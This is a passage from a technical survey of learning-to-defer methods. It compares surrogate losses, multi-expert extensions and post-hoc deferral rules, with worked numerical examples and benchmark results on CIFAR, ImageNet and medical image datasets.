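The usual deferral loss counts only errors. Suppose that consulting the expert also incurs a fixed fee c0 between 0 and 1. On an example that the expert gets wrong, deferring then costs 1 + c0, more than any other option. The cost-margin weights for that example are 1 + c0 for the true label, c0 for every wrong label and 0 for deferring. Without the fee, the wrong labels would have zero weight.

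This amounts to label smoothing, a training technique that treats every wrong label as slightly right. A little of it does no harm, but here the amount grows with the fee and the number of labels. Take an input on which the expert is always wrong. The expected weight of label i is P(i | x) + c0, and the K weights add up to 1 + K · c0. The shares at the minimum are proportional to the weights, so

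s_i = (P(i | x) + c0) / (1 + K · c0)

With 100 labels, a fee of 0.3 and a true label that is certain, the true label gets a share of 1.3 / 31 = 0.042 and each wrong label gets 0.3 / 31 = 0.0097. Together the wrong labels get 96 percent of the total. If the two most likely labels instead have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their shares differ by only 0.0032. The order is still correct, so the loss is consistent, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily reverse the two.

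Narasimhan and colleagues showed the effect on CIFAR-100, with an 8-layer network as the base model and a 32-layer network as the expert. As they raised c0 from 0 towards 1, the base model's accuracy fell even on its training images, a sign of underfitting. Its predicted probabilities also became more evenly spread over the labels.

Narasimhan and colleagues' version of the loss used 1 + c0 as the largest cost on every example. They concede that the original loss, which takes the maximum separately for each example, avoids the smoothing where the expert is right, because the largest cost there is 1 and the wrong labels have weight 0. The smoothing remains where the expert is wrong, which is where the system most needs a good classifier. The one-vs-all loss underfits in a similar way once it includes a fee. Their remedy is to fit the deferral rule after training the base model.

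Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, kept the joint training and changed the loss. The Bayes-optimal rule compares the expert only with the best label, so only the best label needs the extra weight c0. Nobody knows the best label during training, and the repair uses the model's current favourite instead:

L = − log s_y − c0 · 1[m ≠ y] · log(max_i s_i) − (1 − c0) · 1[m = y] · log s_defer

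The maximum is over the K labels. When the label is certain and the expert is always wrong, the true label's share at the minimum is now 1. When the top two labels have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their shares differ by (0.1 + 0.3) / 1.3 = 0.31, about a hundred times as much as before.

Liu and colleagues proved that the repaired loss is consistent in its softmax, one-vs-all and asymmetric forms. The main step shows that giving the extra weight to any label other than the most probable one raises the lowest achievable loss. However, the repaired loss is not convex, because it switches labels when the model's highest-scoring label changes. The theorem also doesn't rule out that training reinforces a wrong label for a while if that label scores highest early on.

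The repair was tested on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who knew the label 94 percent of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the average loss, including fees, multiplied by 100.

| | Fee 0.1, original | Fee 0.1, repaired | Fee 0.4, original | Fee 0.4, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.18 | 20.56 | 35.32 | 24.41 |
| One-vs-all | 24.69 | 22.86 | 50.65 | 25.20 |
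| Asymmetric softmax | 22.11 | 21.71 | 35.11 | 23.42 |

The original versions here already take the maximum separately for each example, so the workaround that Narasimhan and colleagues describe is not enough. At a fee of 0.4, the original and repaired softmax systems both deferred about 12 or 13 percent of the images. Fees therefore account for roughly 5 points of each system's loss, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from wrong answers. At the same fee, the repaired asymmetric softmax kept 98 percent of the images and did about 12 points better than the original loss.

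The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. For the softmax loss at a fee of 0.4, the repair lowered the loss from 19.24 to 15.20. It made no difference without data augmentation at fees of 0.1 or 0.2.

### Models that cannot represent every rule

Suppose that the model must be linear, and that some linear model would make no errors when combined with the expert. Training should find that model or another as good. A surrogate loss with this property is called realizable H-consistent, where H is the family of allowed models. Whenever some model in H has a deferral loss of zero (the "realizable" case), every model in H that minimises the surrogate must also have a deferral loss of zero.

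Mozannar and colleagues proved that neither the 2020 softmax loss nor the one-vs-all loss has this property.

For the softmax loss, the difficulty arises on examples that the expert gets right. The loss is lowest when the true label and deferral have a share of one half each. A model that confidently picks one of the two makes no error, but the other option's share goes to zero and its logarithm makes the loss arbitrarily large. Training can therefore prefer a less confident model that makes some errors. Mozannar and colleagues' alternative puts the two shares inside one logarithm:

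L_RS = − 2 · log(s_y + 1[m = y] · s_defer)

When the expert is right, a high share for either the true label or deferral is enough to make L_RS small. If the true label has a share of 0.5 and deferral has 0.3, L_RS is 0.45, while the 2020 loss is 1.90. L_RS goes to zero as the sum of the two shares approaches 1, but the 2020 loss never gets close to zero on such an example.

The proof of realizable H-consistency requires a family of models that is closed under scaling, which means that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the family. Linear models have this property, as do many neural networks. When the perfect model's scores are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the share of the winning option, which is always a correct one, approaches 1 on every example, and the loss approaches zero. If the system picks a wrong label, that label's share is at least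 as large as the true label's and at least as large as deferral's. The shares of the true label and deferral then add up to at most 2/3, so the loss is at least 0.81. A model with an average loss of zero therefore makes no errors.

A classifier trained this way may be inaccurate on the inputs that the system defers, because L_RS is already low wherever the deferral share is high and the expert is right. That is a problem if the expert is ever unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in the ordinary cross-entropy over the K labels, which also gives the classifier more examples to learn from. With the extra term, the loss is no longer realizable H-consistent, so they tune the deferral threshold on validation data.

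They did not manage to settle whether L_RS is also consistent in the usual sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They started from an exact way of rewriting the true deferral loss. If deferring costs c on an example, the loss is

c · 1[not the true label] + (1 − c) · 1[neither the true label nor deferral]

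Choosing the true label makes both terms zero. Deferring leaves c, and a wrong label costs c + (1 − c) = 1. Mao and colleagues then replaced the two indicators with smooth functions of the shares:

L = c · Ψ(s_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(s_y + s_defer)

Here Ψ is a function that decreases to 0 as its argument goes to 1. With Ψ(u) = −log u and c equal to the expert's error, this is L_RS without the factor of 2.

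With Ψ(u) = 1 − u, the mean absolute error, the loss is consistent and realizable H-consistent for any cost of deferring, including costs with a fee. It also satisfies an H-consistency bound, which limits how far a model's deferral loss can exceed the best in H, given how far its surrogate loss exceeds the best in H. The bound contains a correction for what H cannot represent, and in learning to defer this correction may remain even when H contains a perfect model. Therefore, neither an H-consistency bound nor realizable H-consistency guarantees the other.

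### Several experts in one softmax

With J experts, the standard extension of the Mozannar–Sontag loss gives the network K + J outputs and adds one term for each expert who is right:

L = − log s_y − Σ_{j correct} log s_j

If expert j is right with probability q_j, the same derivation as before gives shares of η_i / (1 + Σ_j q_j) for the labels and q_j / (1 + Σ_j q_j) for the experts. The best option still gets the largest share, but the divisor grows with every expert. In the example with three labels and an expert who is right 70 percent of the time, the top label's share was 0.294 and the next label's was 0.176. With twenty such experts, even if they are copies of one another, the divisor is 15 and the shares fall to 0.033 and 0.020.

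*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that with several experts the classifier underfits even without a fee. They trained a small network on ImageNet and added simulated dog experts, each with five breeds of its own. An expert was right 85 percent of the time on its own breeds and 75 percent on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding experts could only lower an optimal system's error, but the softmax system's error rose from 42.7 percent with four experts to 48.0 percent with twenty, and with the one-vs-all loss it rose from 45.8 to 66.6 percent. On Chaoyang, a medical image dataset with real human annotators, the softmax system's error rose from 1.32 percent with two experts to 3.35 percent with eight.

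Liu and colleagues blame the growing divisor for both failures, but that explanation doesn't fit the one-vs-all loss very well, because when that loss is at its minimum, each label's output equals the label's own probability, however many experts there are. A more likely cause is that each added expert adds a term to the loss, which gives the experts more influence on the layers they share with the classifier.

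Their repair, PiCCE ("pick the confident and correct expert"), keeps at most one expert term per example, the one for the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. Choosing the highest-scoring expert regardless of correctness would not work, because the loss would jump whenever the highest score passed from an expert who is right to one who is wrong. On ImageNet, PiCCE kept the softmax system's error between 41.3 and 42.1 percent for every number of experts. On Chaoyang, the error still rose, but only from 1.22 to 2.04 percent.

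The consistency proof for PiCCE assumes that adding the best expert to a group always raises the chance that somebody in it is right by more than adding any other expert would. Liu and colleagues call this condition mild, but it can fail when two experts are very similar. If a group already contains a slightly worse copy of the best expert, adding the best expert helps very little, and adding a weaker expert with different strengths helps much more. Successive versions of a language model could easily be this similar. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for consistency, so PiCCE may still work in such cases.

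*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* describes how, when two experts are both right, PiCCE raises the score of the one that already scores higher and lowers the other's. A small early lead can then become permanent, and a specialist who is rarely needed may never be chosen. In a simulation built to test this, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on examples where another expert was also right.

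*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extends the losses with realizable H-consistency to several experts, but it has to exclude the logarithm. When N experts are right on an example, the true label's own term in the loss has the coefficient 1 − N, which is negative when N is two or more. With a logarithm, the network could then lower the loss without limit by pushing the true label's share towards zero. The mean absolute error avoids this because it is bounded. If only errors count, the loss reduces to 1 minus the combined share of all the correct options, and it keeps both the realizable guarantee and an H-consistency bound.

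These guarantees did not help much in training. The gradient of this loss is close to zero when the correct options have a small combined share, so a network that starts out badly gets little correction. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* reports a classifier accuracy of about 10 percent for this loss in a comparison on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

The same paper proposes a decoupled loss, which uses a softmax for the labels and a separate sigmoid for each expert:

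L = − log p_y − (λ / J) · Σ_j [t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j)]

Here p_y is the true label's softmax probability, u_j is the estimated probability that expert j is right, and t_j is 1 if expert j is right on this example and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the experts count in total, and dividing by J keeps that total the same as the number of experts grows. At the loss's minimum, every output equals the probability it estimates. The system uses the most probable label or the expert most likely to be right, whichever has the higher estimated probability. With one expert and λ = 1, the loss is the same as a hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues had already proposed in 2022 to estimate the two kinds of probability.

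The CIFAR-10 comparison used simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The classifier columns give the accuracy of the classifier on all images, without deferral.

| | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Trained without deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
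| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Standard softmax extension | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Every method except the decoupled loss did worse than a classifier that never defers. Underfitting explains only part of the standard softmax extension's shortfall. With 32 experts, its classifier was still right on 87.2 percent of the images, but the whole system was right on 71.2 percent, so most of the lost accuracy came from deferring images the classifier would have got right.

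The asymmetric softmax solved the calibration problem for one expert, but with 32 experts, the errors in all their estimates feed back into the classifier because each estimate has the label scores in its denominator.

Overlapping experts are the hardest case for the older losses, but the gaps between losses are much smaller on real human answers. On CIFAR-10H, with 20 annotators' answers per image and a pretrained network with fixed features, the decoupled loss reached 96.2 percent. The mean absolute error loss reached 94.6 percent, and the others were between 95.3 and 96.0 percent.

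Training with any of these losses requires every expert's prediction on every example, which is expensive if the experts are people or large models. By choosing at most one expert to query per example, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40 percent of the queries.

Incomplete records can also make a consistent loss inefficient. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* analyses training data in which a paid source of information, such as a retrieved document, is available for only some examples. The usual correction gives those examples more weight. Suppose an action never makes an error and always costs 0.1, the source is available for a random half of the examples, and the cost bound in the weights is 2. The estimated cost of the action then has a standard deviation of 0.06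 over 1,000 examples, entirely because the number of examples that include the source varies by chance.

The decoupled loss avoids most of these problems by making the training much less joint. If the classifier and the expert estimates use separate networks, the loss splits into two parts that share no parameters, so in principle it doesn't matter whether they are trained together or one after the other. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the two approaches differed in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sharing one network between the two parts raised accuracy by about 0.4 points.

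With separate networks, the classifier learns to predict the label on every input, regardless of who will handle it. Linear models trained this way would fail on the earlier two-group example, just as the confidence baseline does.

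## Fitting the deferral rule after the base model is trained

A fee for consulting the expert changes when the system should defer, but not which label is most likely to be right. With the joint losses, the fee still affects the label scores, so the classifier underfits. Narasimhan and colleagues train the classifier without the fee, then add it through a post-hoc estimator, which is a deferral rule fitted after the base model is trained.

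Two methods have been proposed for fitting the deferral rule after the base model is trained. Threshold correction estimates how likely the base model and the expert are to be wrong, then compares the two estimates, taking into account the fee for deferring. Rejector training learns the decision to defer directly.

### Threshold correction

The Bayes-optimal rule for deferral depends on the label probabilities, the expert's chance of error and the fee. The designer knows the fee, so only the other two need estimating. Write π_y(x) for the estimated probability of label y, and ε(x) for the estimated chance that the expert is wrong. The system defers when

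1 − max_y π_y(x) ≥ ε(x) + c0

and otherwise predicts the label with the highest π. This is a plug-in rule, because it puts estimates into the Bayes-optimal rule in place of the true probabilities.

A single network supplies both estimates. It computes a score for each label and a score g_defer from the same learned features, and its training minimises a hybrid loss with no fee in it:

L = − log p_y + 1[m = y] · φ(g_defer) + 1[m ≠ y] · φ(−g_defer)

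This is the decoupled loss for a single expert, with λ = 1. The first term fits the labels, and the other two, with φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)) as before, fit the expert's chance of being right. After training, the softmax over the labels gives π(x), and ε(x) is 1 − σ(g_defer), where σ is the sigmoid. (The main text of the paper omits the "1 −", but the decision rules in the supplementary material for *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* require it.)

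The one-vs-all loss alone would also estimate the expert's accuracy well, but with many labels it often gives high scores to several at once. On CIFAR-100, its label probabilities had consistently higher log-loss than the hybrid's.

Since c0 isn't used in training, a designer can change it at any time. The table applies three fees to the same estimates for four invented inputs.

| | Base model's error, 1 − max π | Expert's error, ε | Difference | c0 = 0 | c0 = 0.1 | c0 = 0.3 |
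|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | defer | defer | keep |
| Input 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | defer | defer | defer |
| Input 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | defer | keep | keep |
| Input 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 | keep | keep | keep |

The base model's confidence is lowest on input 4, so a confidence threshold would defer it first. Threshold correction leaves it with the base model at every fee, because the expert is even more likely to get it wrong. The differences also show how to set the fee when the expert's time is limited. If the expert can take only one of these four inputs, any fee between 0.20 and 0.40 defers only input 2.

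With c0 = 0, this is the same comparison as in the confidence baseline, except that one network with shared features makes both estimates.

The rule uses the base model's probabilities to estimate the cost of answering, so overconfidence can make the system keep an answer when deferring would cost less. Suppose the base model gives its top label a probability of 0.9 but is right only 60 percent of the time on such inputs. With an expert error of 0.2 and a fee of 0.1, deferring has an expected cost of 0.3, and keeping the answer has an expected cost of 0.4. The rule estimates the cost of keeping the answer as 0.1, so the system doesn't defer.

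### Rejector training

Rejector training begins with a base model that minimises the Mozannar–Sontag loss without a fee. It then freezes the label scores and fits one new function, r(x). The system defers when r(x) is positive. The loss for this step is

L_rej = 1[h(x) ≠ y] · φ(r) + (c0 + 1[m ≠ y]) · φ(−r)

where h(x) is the frozen base model's prediction. Since φ(r) falls as r rises, the first term favours deferring, and it counts only when the base model is wrong. The second term favours keeping the base model's answer, and its weight is the cost of using the expert. With a fee of 0.1, the weights are as follows.

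| | Weight for deferring | Weight for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only the base model right | 0 | 1.1 |
| Only the expert right | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 1.1 |

To find the optimal rejector, let a be the base model's chance of error on an input, and let b be the expert's chance of error plus the fee. The expected loss on that input is a · φ(r) + b · φ(−r). The slope of φ(r) is −(1 − σ(r)) and the slope of φ(−r) is σ(r), so the minimum is where

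− a · (1 − σ(r)) + b · σ(r) = 0

which gives σ(r) = a / (a + b). The rejector is positive when σ(r) is above one half, and that happens exactly when a is greater than b. It therefore defers when the base model's expected error exceeds the expected cost of the expert.

In this derivation, a is the frozen model's actual error rate, regardless of the probabilities it outputs. The optimal rejector therefore makes the right choice even when the base model is overconfident, a case where threshold correction can fail.

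The drawback is that each new fee requires a new rejector, because c0 is now part of the training loss. The old one cannot generally be adjusted, because r depends only on the ratio of a to b. Suppose a = 0.50 and b = 0.40 on one input, and a = 0.05 and b = 0.04 on another. Both have σ(r) = 0.556. If the fee rises by 0.05, the system should still defer the first input (0.50 against 0.45) but keep the second (0.05 against 0.09), which no rule based on r alone can do.

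Fitting a new rejector takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. Narasimhan and colleagues write the rejector r(x) as the estimated probability that the expert is right, minus the top label's estimated probability, plus a correction g(x). Both estimates come from the first stage, so only g needs training. If the estimates were exact, setting g to −c0 everywhere would give the right decisions. Otherwise, training g can correct for their errors.

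### What a poor base model does to the guarantees

Let R be the expected deferral loss of the finished system and R* the lowest loss that any system could achieve. For threshold correction, Narasimhan and colleagues proved that

R − R* ≤ (1 + c0) · E[Σ_y |P(y | x) − π_y(x)|] + 2 · E[|P(m ≠ y | x) − ε(x)|]

The excess loss is at most 1 + c0 times the average error in the label probabilities, plus twice the average error in the estimate of the expert's error rate. If these average errors are 0.10 and 0.05 and the fee c0 is 0.2, the excess is at most 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22.

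The proof uses the rule's choice of the option with the lowest estimated loss. The rule picks a worse option than the best one only if the loss estimate is too low for the option it picks or too high for the best one, so the excess loss is at most the sum of those two errors.

The bound for rejector training has a different form:

R − R* ≤ G(excess surrogate loss of the rejector) + (error rate of h − lowest possible error rate)

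G is some increasing function with G(0) = 0. The theorem requires the expert's cost to stay above a positive minimum on every example. When the expert is correct, that cost is exactly the fee c0, so the theorem does not cover a system without a fee, and the bound loosens as the fee approaches zero.

Both bounds include a term for the base model that improving the deferral rule cannot remove. If the base model errs on 30 percent of inputs and the best possible classifier on 5 percent, the second bound still allows an excess of 0.25 even with a perfect deferral rule. Narasimhan and colleagues call this dependence on a reliable base model the main limitation of their approach.

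The second bound is loose for specialised base models, though. Errors on deferred inputs do not affect the system's loss, so a base model that is poor only where the expert takes over can still be part of a very good system. The proof in the supplementary material first counts the base model's extra errors only where the Bayes-optimal rule would keep the input, but then drops that restriction to get a simpler formula, so the bound also counts extra errors on inputs that the rule would defer.

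### Experiments with specialist experts

The first experiment uses artificial points in a plane, split equally between two groups. One group has two round clusters, one for each label, and a straight line separates them as well as any classifier could. The other has two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate. The base model is linear. The expert was trained only on the rings and can use squares and products of the coordinates, so it can draw a circle between them. Narasimhan and colleagues ran 250 trials, each with eleven deferral fees from 0 to 0.5, and plotted the whole system's accuracy against the share of points deferred.

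Rejector training matched or beat the Mozannar–Sontag and one-vs-all losses at most fees. It also beat threshold correction, which needs accurate label probabilities that a linear model cannot provide on these data. Because Chow's rule ignores the expert's errors, it did much worse than threshold correction when the system deferred many points.

In the experiments on real images, an 8-layer network could defer to a 56-layer one trained on only half the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a small network, MobileNet-v2, could defer to a larger one, EfficientNet-B0, trained only on dogs. Both estimators beat the two joint losses at most of the fees, most clearly when the system deferred only a few images. Threshold correction did slightly better than rejector training, reversing their earlier order. This suggests that the networks estimated both kinds of probability well enough.

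When the penalty for deferring was high, models trained with the joint losses did significantly worse than an ordinary classifier that never defers. Chow's rule again fell far behind when it deferred many images, because the images it sent to the specialist included classes that the specialist had never seen.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tested adaptive inference, which saves computation by using a large model only for difficult inputs. This time they trained the large models on all the classes and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per answer. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both estimators clearly beat the joint losses, especially at low computing budgets, but only matched or slightly beat Chow's rule. The large model was accurate on nearly everything, so there was little to gain from predicting its errors.

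The experts in all the main-text experiments were models. A learned estimate of ε(x) may work less well for people, whose mistakes can depend on fatigue or on information that the model doesn't have.

Narasimhan and colleagues also tried training the rejector on a base model trained with plain cross-entropy, without the expert's predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this version did worse at most fees. At least one of their own estimators beat the confidence baseline at almost every fee. They attribute both results to learning the labels and the defer score together in the first stage. The better versions are therefore post-hoc only with respect to the fee, because training the base model still requires the expert's predictions.

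### Starting from an existing model

That requirement is a problem if the base model is a large language model that already exists. Retraining it could take weeks or months, according to Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. Their method leaves the base model untouched and learns only which of J experts, if any, should replace it:

L = − 1[h(x) = y] · log s_0 − Σ_j (1 − c_j) · log s_j

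Here s_0 is the share for keeping the base model's answer, s_j is the share for expert j, and c_j, between 0 and 1, is that expert's cost on the example. The softmax covers these J + 1 options. The score for keeping the answer is fixed at the base model's top label score, so training adjusts only the experts' scores.

This is the Mozannar–Sontag loss with the whole base model in place of the K labels. At the minimum, each option's share is proportional to 1 minus its expected cost. If the base model is right half the time and two experts have expected costs of 0.4 and 0.5, the shares are proportional to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the system picks the first expert. A fee cannot make the label scores less distinct, because the loss contains no trainable label scores.

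Mao and colleagues proved a bound that adds a term for the base model to a term for the deferral rule, like the bound for rejector training. With the logistic loss, each term shrinks with the square root of that stage's excess surrogate loss. For example, if the base model's surrogate loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, its term is at most √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1.

They also proved realizable H-consistency when each expert's cost is a constant fee. This guarantee covers very little because, with a positive fee, a system can have zero loss only if it never defers and its base model is perfect. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* lists the 2023 losses as lacking realizable H-consistency in general. It derives new two-stage losses that have this property for a base model with one expert and, under further assumptions, with several.

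In the experiments, a 4-layer network could defer to networks of 10, 16 and 28 layers. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| System accuracy | Base model alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no fee | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN, fees 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10, no fee | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
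| CIFAR-10, fees 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

Accuracy rose with each added expert, but each new expert was also a larger network than the last. Without a fee, the system could send every image to the largest expert, and the results table doesn't report that expert's accuracy on its own. Mao and colleagues did not compare their loss with other methods because they knew of no established baseline for this setting.

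The argument that the 2022 estimators cannot use a base model already trained with cross-entropy is too strong, because the rejector loss accepts any frozen classifier. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the loss with such a frozen base model, although this version did worse than their other versions.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

An existing model can also defer without further training by using a confidence threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested when a learned rule does better. A confidence threshold uses only the base model's side of the Bayes-optimal comparison, so it doesn't account for how well the expert would do.

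The first experiment measured how much the expert's confidence adds to the base model's, by comparing the two on every image. This is useless in practice because the expert, which needs more compute, has to run every time. The base model was MobileNet-v2, and the expert was an EfficientNet-B0 trained on all 119 ImageNet dog classes plus some share of the other images. When the expert had seen all the other images, its confidence added little. When it had seen only 4 or 2 percent of them, the gain was large, because the system could use the expert's confidence to defer only dogs.

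A practical rule has to predict the expert's performance from the base model's output. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network on held-out data, with the base model's label probabilities as its only input, and tried three targets:

- Diff-01 predicts the difference between two zeros or ones, whether the expert is right minus whether the base model is right.
- Diff-Prob predicts the difference between the probabilities that the two models give the true label.
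- MaxProb predicts the expert's confidence, from which the system then subtracts the base model's own.

In each case, the system defers when the resulting difference exceeds the fee. An exact Diff-01 score is the difference between the two chances of being right, so the same trained network works for every fee. A network trained as a rejector cannot be reused across fees in this way, because its score depends on a ratio.

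The learned rules beat the confidence threshold with the dog specialist, mainly when the system deferred few images. They also beat it on CIFAR-100 when 10 or 25 of the classes had random training labels. The confidence threshold wasted deferrals on images from those classes, whereas the learned rules avoided deferring them. In a third test, many classes had only 50 training images instead of 500, but the test set was balanced. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, and Diff-01 learned to defer images from them.

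The learned rules gained little or nothing when there was no specialist, label noise or shift in the data. If the expert's probabilities are close to the true ones, the base model is already trained to estimate the same probabilities. If the expert's errors can't be predicted from the base model's output, the best prediction is a constant, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

Fitting the rule afterwards can also do harm. When the dog specialist had seen 8 percent of the other images, Diff-01 fitted its training data well but failed on new images, even though its network was small, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

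### Budgets and fairness constraints

A hospital may have to limit how many cases it sends to doctors, or how differently the system treats two groups of patients. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, showed that the optimal rule under such a constraint scores each option by its chance of being right minus a multiple k of its contribution to the constraint, then picks the option with the highest score. With several constraints, the rule subtracts one such term for each.

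When deferrals are capped, the resulting rule is threshold correction with k in place of c0. The designer sets k on validation data so that the share of deferred inputs meets the cap.

Demographic parity, a fairness constraint, requires the system to make positive predictions at about the same rate for two groups. The expert's decisions count towards those rates, so the deferral rule also needs an estimate of how likely the expert is to give a positive answer. The classifier's threshold also differs between the groups, and the best thresholds depend on which cases the system defers. Fixing the classifier in advance can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. Charusaie and Samadi therefore estimate all the probabilities first, then choose the classifier and the deferral rule together.

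The optimal rule sometimes has to defer at random. If the data consist of a few types of input and the rule must defer all inputs of a type or none, choosing the types that make the best use of the expert's limited time is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is no longer NP-hard if the rule can defer a random share of one type.

Charusaie and Samadi also warn against turning each training example into a single label, "defer" or "keep", because one such label can't record both whether the base model is right and whether the expert is right. For example, if the label is "defer" whenever the expert is right, the labels are the same whether the base model gets those examples right or wrong. Charusaie and Samadi proved that, for any deterministic method of this kind, two data distributions can produce identical labels but need different rules. The right rule has a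 loss of at most 1/3 on its own distribution, and the other rule has a loss of 2/3. Rejector training avoids this problem because its loss has separate weights for whether the base model is right and whether the expert is right.

The first experiment used real human judgments. The COMPAS dataset covers 7,214 criminal defendants, and for 1,000 of them, people read a case description and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. The method achieved smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, including one by Madras and colleagues, but it was not necessarily more accurate when fairness didn't matter. The second experiment predicted income from 1.6 million census survey records, with a simulated expert who was right for 85 percent of white people and 60 percent of others. The system stayed within its fairness limits on the test data,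 and its accuracy rose as the limits were relaxed.

### Density-ratio losses

In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) base deferral on the kind of data each model would do well on. They weight each example by exp(−ℓ/γ), where ℓ is the model's loss on it and the "temperature" γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the loss grows. The weighted data form the model's "ideal distribution". The base model and the expert each have one, and the system defers an input that is sufficiently more typical of the expert's distribution than of the base model's.

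Estimating the ratio of two distributions is equivalent to training a classifier to tell them apart. The loss on each example is therefore

L = exp(−ℓ_base / γ) · λ_keep(s) + exp(−ℓ_expert / γ) · λ_defer(s)

where s is the score, and λ_keep and λ_defer are the two sides of a binary loss, such as the squared error. Rejector training weights each side by the other option's cost, while this loss weights each side by how well its own option does.

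Suppose ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ is 0.5. A right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. If the base model is right 50 percent of the time and the expert 70 percent, their average weights are 0.568 and 0.741. The optimal score corresponds to a probability of 0.568 / (0.568 + 0.741) = 0.434 for keeping the answer, so the system defers if there is no fee.

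With a fee, taking the exponential of each input's average loss would reproduce the Bayes-optimal rule exactly, but this is impractical because most inputs appear in the data with only one label. The usable loss instead averages the exponentials of the individual losses. For errors counted as 0 or 1, Soen and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent if the two models have suitable temperatures, which must differ when there is a fee. For other losses, their bound leaves a gap that disappears when the input fully determines the label.

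The guarantee also holds for only one fee at a time. For example, on a second input, the base model might be right 10 percent of the time and the expert 25 percent. At the same temperature of 0.5, this input's score corresponds to 0.387, so the system would defer it before the input in the previous example. But deferring it improves accuracy by only 15 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other input, so if the expert had time for only one of them, the system would choose the wrong one.

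The system nevertheless did well in experiments across a range of deferral rates, with equal temperatures and a single trained score. Soen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, PathMNIST (tissue samples) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). The tests covered clean data and settings with label noise, rare classes or a specialist expert. The experts were again models. They compared the system with methods including a confidence threshold, the two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues, Diff-01 and MaxProb, with 11 runs for each setting.

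On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. On the corrupted data, the density-ratio method came first or second. It was generally better than the confidence threshold and the two-stage loss, both of which did extremely badly with the DermaMNIST specialist. The two-stage loss did well on PathMNIST at deferral rates below about 30 percent, but fell well behind at higher rates.

Diff-01 was the closest competitor. It beat the density-ratio method on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on DermaMNIST with a specialist, although its results varied more on DermaMNIST. It failed badly with the PathMNIST specialist, possibly because it overfitted again. One of the two density-ratio versions, which measures loss by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, also lost accuracy with that specialist. The other version, which uses a generalised form of cross-entropy, did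 not, but it was less accurate in other settings.

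## Cost-margin weights and per-action loss prediction

A rejector learns one comparison, between the base model and the expert. Adding retrieval and abstention makes four actions, so there are six pairs to compare and each training question has a row of four losses. Jiang and colleagues adapted both original methods to this loss matrix. Their version of the Mozannar–Sontag loss trains a classifier on weighted copies of each question, which they call row replication. Their version of the post-hoc estimators trains one regressor per action to predict that action's loss. Both train only the router and leave the base model and the expert unchanged.

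### Row replication

Row replication makes four copies of each training question and labels each copy with a different action. Each copy has a cost-margin weight, which is the largest of the question's four losses minus the loss of that copy's action. A multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for more than two classes, is then trained on all the weighted copies. For a new question, the classifier gives each action a probability, and the router takes the most probable action.

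In the running example, the largest loss is 2.05 for question A and 1.00 for question B, which gives these weights:

| | Direct | Retrieve | Defer | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0 | 0.45 | 1.935 | 1.05 |
| Question B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0 |
| Mean weight | 0.475 | 0.675 | 1.41 | 0.525 |
| Share at the minimum | 0.154 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.170 |

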